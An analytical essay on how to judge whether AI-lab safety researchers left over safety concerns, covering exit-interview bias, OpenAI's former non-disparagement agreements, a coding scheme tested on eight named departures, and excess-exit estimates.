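Departing staff tend to be polite. When John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, he wrote that he was "incredibly grateful" for his time there and called it "a special place", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI the same week, wrote that he was proud of the team at Google. Both may have been sincere, but people who leave in anger often write similar things because they need references and may work with the same colleagues again, so a warm farewell is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The parts of Jumper's post that Mint quotes also don't mention that he had moved from scientific research to AI coding tools before he left, which could be an ordinary reason to go.

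Employers often use exit interviews to ask people why they are leaving, but researchers have doubted the answers for decades. In 1969 Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons people gave in exit interviews with those they gave in later questionnaires and found only weak agreement. In the interviews, people seemed to hold back their opinions and choose reasons that would sound acceptable.

Personnel managers are more trusting. In *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 Australian practitioners, and about 90% thought leavers were at least somewhat honest. The survey did not test whether they were right, and the sample grew from ten people who passed the survey on to their contacts. Most respondents also said the interview took place on the employee's final day, when it is easy to mix it up with paperwork and farewells.

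Exit interviews would not be enough to identify safety-motivated departures, even if everyone answered honestly. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews with a panel study of the same population of hospital nurses. The panel study compared nurses who resigned with those who stayed, and the paper attributed the weakness of exit interviews partly to their lack of this comparison group.

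The share of departing safety staff who were worried about their lab's conduct doesn't show whether worry drove them out, unless it is compared with the share among those who stayed. Suppose 80 of a lab's 100 safety staff are seriously worried, and 20 people leave, 16 of them worried. Worried staff and the others left at the same rate, 20%, so worry made no difference. But an analyst who talked only to the leavers would find that 80% were worried and might conclude that worry drove them out.

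Believing that AI is dangerous can't by itself explain why someone left a lab, because many of those who stay are worried too. After Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and was staying, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him as writing that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

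People can also exaggerate a safety motive, because leaving on principle sounds better than leaving over a missed promotion, and a resignation over safety now gets far more attention than one over pay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing money if they spoke candidly, because their exit agreements tied their vested equity to a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The Vox report that made the terms public, quoted by Willison (2024), said the equity was probably worth millions of dollars. People who signed could still lose the equity if they later broke the terms, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.

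The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the agreements to at least 2017, two years earlier than Obsolete did. Money may explain the difference. A former employee from 2017 replied that OpenAI was still a non-profit then and that the threat to equity applied only to people employed after 2019.

OpenAI soon backed down. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides, according to Quartz.

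It is unclear how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) put the number at a majority of past employees. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Fallout* noted that anyone still bound could not say so. Some of the release emails covered only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which seemed to leave the secrecy term in force, so one former employee asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning the release in public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five of them had by then said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

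Terms like these can make a count of motives unreliable. Suppose 20 people leave a lab, ten over safety and ten for routine reasons, and eight of the safety leavers would say why publicly if they were free to. That leaves 12 silent leavers, of whom two (17%) left over safety. If an exit agreement keeps nine-tenths of those eight quiet, then on average fewer than one person speaks out, and about nine of the 19 silent leavers (48%) left over safety. That is close to the 50% of all leavers who had a safety motive, so silence is almost no evidence of why someone left.

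The agreements also distort trends. Even if OpenAI had lost as many people over safety in 2023 as in 2024, the public count would probably have risen in 2024, because more people became free to say why they left. A lab with strict exit terms can likewise appear to have fewer unhappy leavers than a lab with lenient ones.

The threat to equity may not have been the main reason people stayed quiet, though. One signer, who later sold their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of the model-testing organisation METR, wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. The signer thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements, informal retaliation by labs and the wish to remain a neutral expert did more to discourage criticism.

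OpenAI's changes in May 2024 did not remove those pressures. Confidentiality makes motives especially hard to classify, because someone who left over a specific incident at a lab may be able to say only that they were worried.

### Rules for coding an exit

Researchers write down their rules before they sort free-text answers into categories, which is called coding. A scheme for departures could use five codes and one additional mark.

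| Code | Rule |
|---|---|
| Specific | The person names a safety-related decision, event or practice at the lab and says it contributed to their exit |
| Vague | The person expresses worry about safety but names nothing in particular, or doesn't connect it to leaving |
| Silent | The person gives no reason |
| Denied | The person says that no dispute or worry of this kind lay behind the exit |
| Dismissed | The employer ended the job |
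| Corroborated (added to "specific" or "vague") | The person accepted a cost, or the risk of one, that they could have avoided by waiting or by leaving quietly |

Dismissals need their own code because the employee did not choose to leave, so the motive to classify is the employer's. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about the reason, and a coder can't tell from their statements who is right.

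Two people should code each exit separately, using the same documents and the same closing date. If they agree on 16 exits out of 20, that sounds impressive, but two coders who each labelled half of the exits as safety-motivated at random would agree on about ten. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement, and it would be a reason to tighten the rules before coding more exits.

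### Eight departures as a test

Jan Leike's exit from OpenAI shows why the closing date matters. In his first announcement he wrote only "I resigned", so a coder working that day would have labeled him "silent". Within days he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power, which changes his label to "specific".

Daniel Kokotajlo first said that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. This reason is "vague" under the rule because he named no decision or event. He later told Fortune that the removal of three directors had helped him decide to leave, which makes his reason "specific". It also counts as corroborated because he refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. OpenAI did not take the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

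William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, answered an early question about his exit with "no comment". Anyone who took silence for contentment would have classified his exit as routine. But in their August 2024 letter about California's AI safety bill, he and Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned because they had lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems safely. Based on that letter, Saunders's exit is classified as "vague".

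Andrej Karpathy said that no particular event, issue or drama led to his exit, which is a straightforward denial. John Schulman's exit is harder to classify. He said he was joining Anthropic to focus more on alignment, but also that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He clearly wanted to work on safety, but he denied the disagreement that would make his exit safety-motivated, so it is coded as "denied", though a looser definition would include it.

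Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic warned that the world was in peril without saying why he was leaving, which is "vague".

Alex Turner gave the most detailed reason of the eight. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) objects to Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he says placed no restrictions on using its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent such a deal and had written a 25-page proposal for better terms. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, he left in June 2026 with no new job and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. His reason is coded as "specific", with corroboration.

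It is debatable whether Turner's exit was about safety. He worked on alignment, but he resigned over what people might do with AI rather than over losing control of it. He would count under a definition based on harm, but not under one limited to catastrophic accidents.

Timing also makes exits hard to classify. Turner said he would probably have stayed "a few more months" if Google had not signed the Pentagon deal. He began to think about leaving in February, when he first expected the company to sign, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a Business Insider interview. But he had already made a forecast on January 1 about whether he would leave DeepMind that year. The deal evidently affected when he left, though he might have left by the end of 2026 without it.

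Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His code is "specific" because he named a practice and resigned over it, but a coder who required a past incident would choose "vague". His leaving before any of his Anthropic shares had vested counts as corroboration.

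The next table shows how many of the eight exits count as safety-motivated under different cut-offs. The first column uses only each person's first public statement.

| Cut-off | First statement | All evidence to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and corroborated | 1 | 3 |
| Specific | 2 | 4 |
| Specific or vague | 4 | 6 |
| Everyone except denials | 6 | 6 |

The range widens further if the analyst changes who qualifies. Coxon worked on pretraining, so a count of safety staff would leave him out. If the analyst also excludes objections to military use, Turner drops out too, and the strictest count in the right-hand column falls from three to one.

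These are eight of the best-documented departures from the labs, and each one tests the rules. They aren't a representative sample, so the proportions in the table don't show what share of safety staff leave over safety. To estimate that share, an analyst would have to start from a staff roster and classify every exit, including those nobody wrote about.

The "specific" row is probably the best headline figure. Vague worry is too common among people who stay, and whether someone makes a visible sacrifice depends partly on whether they can afford it. The analyst should still publish the other rows.

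### Forfeited shares and new employers

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff shares there begin to vest only after six. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that people who work at AI companies try to raise the value of their shares by exaggerating the technology's power. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies.

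Forfeited equity is easy to misread because nearly everyone who quits gives some up. Suppose a grant vests in eight equal instalments, one every six months. Someone who leaves after four months loses all of it, and someone who leaves after seven months loses seven-eighths. The press would probably describe only the first exit as a sacrifice. A more useful measure is how much the person could have gained by waiting a little. The first person would have received an eighth of the grant by staying two more months, while the second would have had to wait five months for the same amount.

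Forfeited equity is stronger evidence when the person has no job to go to, because a new employer may replace the lost shares with its own. Even then, it shows only that the person badly wanted to leave, which burnout can also explain.

Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably when their shares had vested. A rule requiring a financial sacrifice will therefore tend to pick out newcomers, even though having vested shares doesn't make longer-serving researchers less sincere.

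A leaver's next employer is weaker evidence of motive than it appears. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, which seems consistent with concern about safety, but Schulman left for Thinking Machines Lab after about half a year. Karpathy, who had denied any dispute, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that would use Claude models to speed up pretraining research, according to Mint. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for a safety job at OpenAI.

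Suppose 30% of people who leave a lab over safety go to Anthropic, compared with 15% of those who leave for other reasons. Learning that someone went to Anthropic then doubles the odds that safety was the motive. If the probability was 30% beforehand, it rises to 46%, so a routine exit is still slightly more likely.

Outsiders can also attribute an exit to a motive that seems to fit, without evidence that it was the reason. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner argued that Dean could not stay after the Pentagon deal without breaking it. When Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues, Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the exit to the deal. On this evidence, Dean's exit would be coded "silent".

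### Counting excess exits

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when death certificates give the wrong cause or none. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of them estimated excess deaths by subtracting the number they would have expected in a normal year from the number that actually occurred. An analyst can do the same with a roster of safety staff:

excess exits = observed exits − (people on the roster × base rate for the period)

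OpenAI had 14 observed exits among safety staff in 2024, about ten more than the 3.7 expected from ordinary turnover. This estimate doesn't rely on people's stated reasons for leaving, which courtesy or exit agreements can distort, and it includes people who never gave a reason.

But the ten excess exits may not all have been over safety. Some of those people may have left because OpenAI closed their team, rivals were recruiting in their field, or they wanted to follow their leader. Conversely, some of the expected exits may have been over safety, because the base rate includes exits like Coxon's.

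A closer comparison group can account for some of the other causes of exits. Suppose a safety team of 40 loses 20 members in the year the lab closes it. At a base rate of 10%, four exits would be expected, so the excess is 16. If closed non-safety teams typically lose 30% of their members, the expected number rises to 12 and the excess falls to eight. In principle, a comparison with teams whose leaders had recently left could similarly account for loyalty, and a comparison with researchers who have equally marketable skills could account for poaching.

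The causes overlap, however. If a researcher quits because the lab closed its safety team, the closure is itself the safety grievance. Someone who followed Leike out of OpenAI may have been loyal to him, shared his objections or both. Subtracting the exits a closure would usually cause may therefore remove some that the analyst wants to count. It would be better to report both figures, 16 and eight, and explain what each includes.

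An excess can also be temporary. After a heatwave, deaths sometimes fall below the normal level for a while, because some of the people who died would otherwise have died within weeks. A dispute can bring resignations forward in the same way. Turner would add to the excess in a count of DeepMind's staff that ended in June 2026, but he might not in one that ended in December, because by his own account he might have left by then anyway. The analyst should keep counting for at least a year after a cluster of exits to see whether departures drop below the base rate.

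Researchers can usefully compare the excess with the number of exits coded as safety-motivated. If a team has ten excess exits and only two people gave a safety reason, either most of the people who left over safety didn't say so, or something else drove most of the excess. Interviews with the other leavers could help show which explanation is right.

### Natural turnover or a pattern

AI companies tend to present departures as a normal part of growth. When Mira Murati and two other executives left OpenAI in September 2024, Altman told staff that leadership changes are natural at companies that grow so quickly, although he admitted that the abruptness was not. Growth does increase departures, because a lab that doubles in size will lose about twice as many people a year at the same attrition rate, even if nobody is unhappier than before. Some departures also followed very large offers from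 rivals.

The companies dispute some of the grievances too. Antena 3 reports that Google told Business Insider it had been receptive to Turner's ideas. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic has said it is taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

But growth and competition for staff affect the whole company, so they don't readily explain why OpenAI's two long-term safety teams lost a much larger share of their members than the rest of the company did.

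Several people who left say that employees lost faith in the company one after another. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders gave compatible reasons, and Kokotajlo put a large sum of money at risk. This account fits the difference in departures between OpenAI's safety teams and its other staff in 2024 better than natural turnover does. But it is partial, because the three knew one another and colleagues who disagreed had less reason to speak up.

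The evidence that this pattern extends to other labs is much weaker. Coxon criticised the race between AI companies rather than any lapse he had seen at Anthropic, and Turner left DeepMind over a military contract. Neither lab has a public roster, so no one can calculate how far departures exceed ordinary turnover.

A lab can have both routine and safety-motivated exits in the same year. A safety team might lose a tenth of its members every year for routine reasons, and one year lose another tenth because they no longer trusted the company. Half of that year's exits would then be routine, even if everyone who spoke to the press had left over safety.
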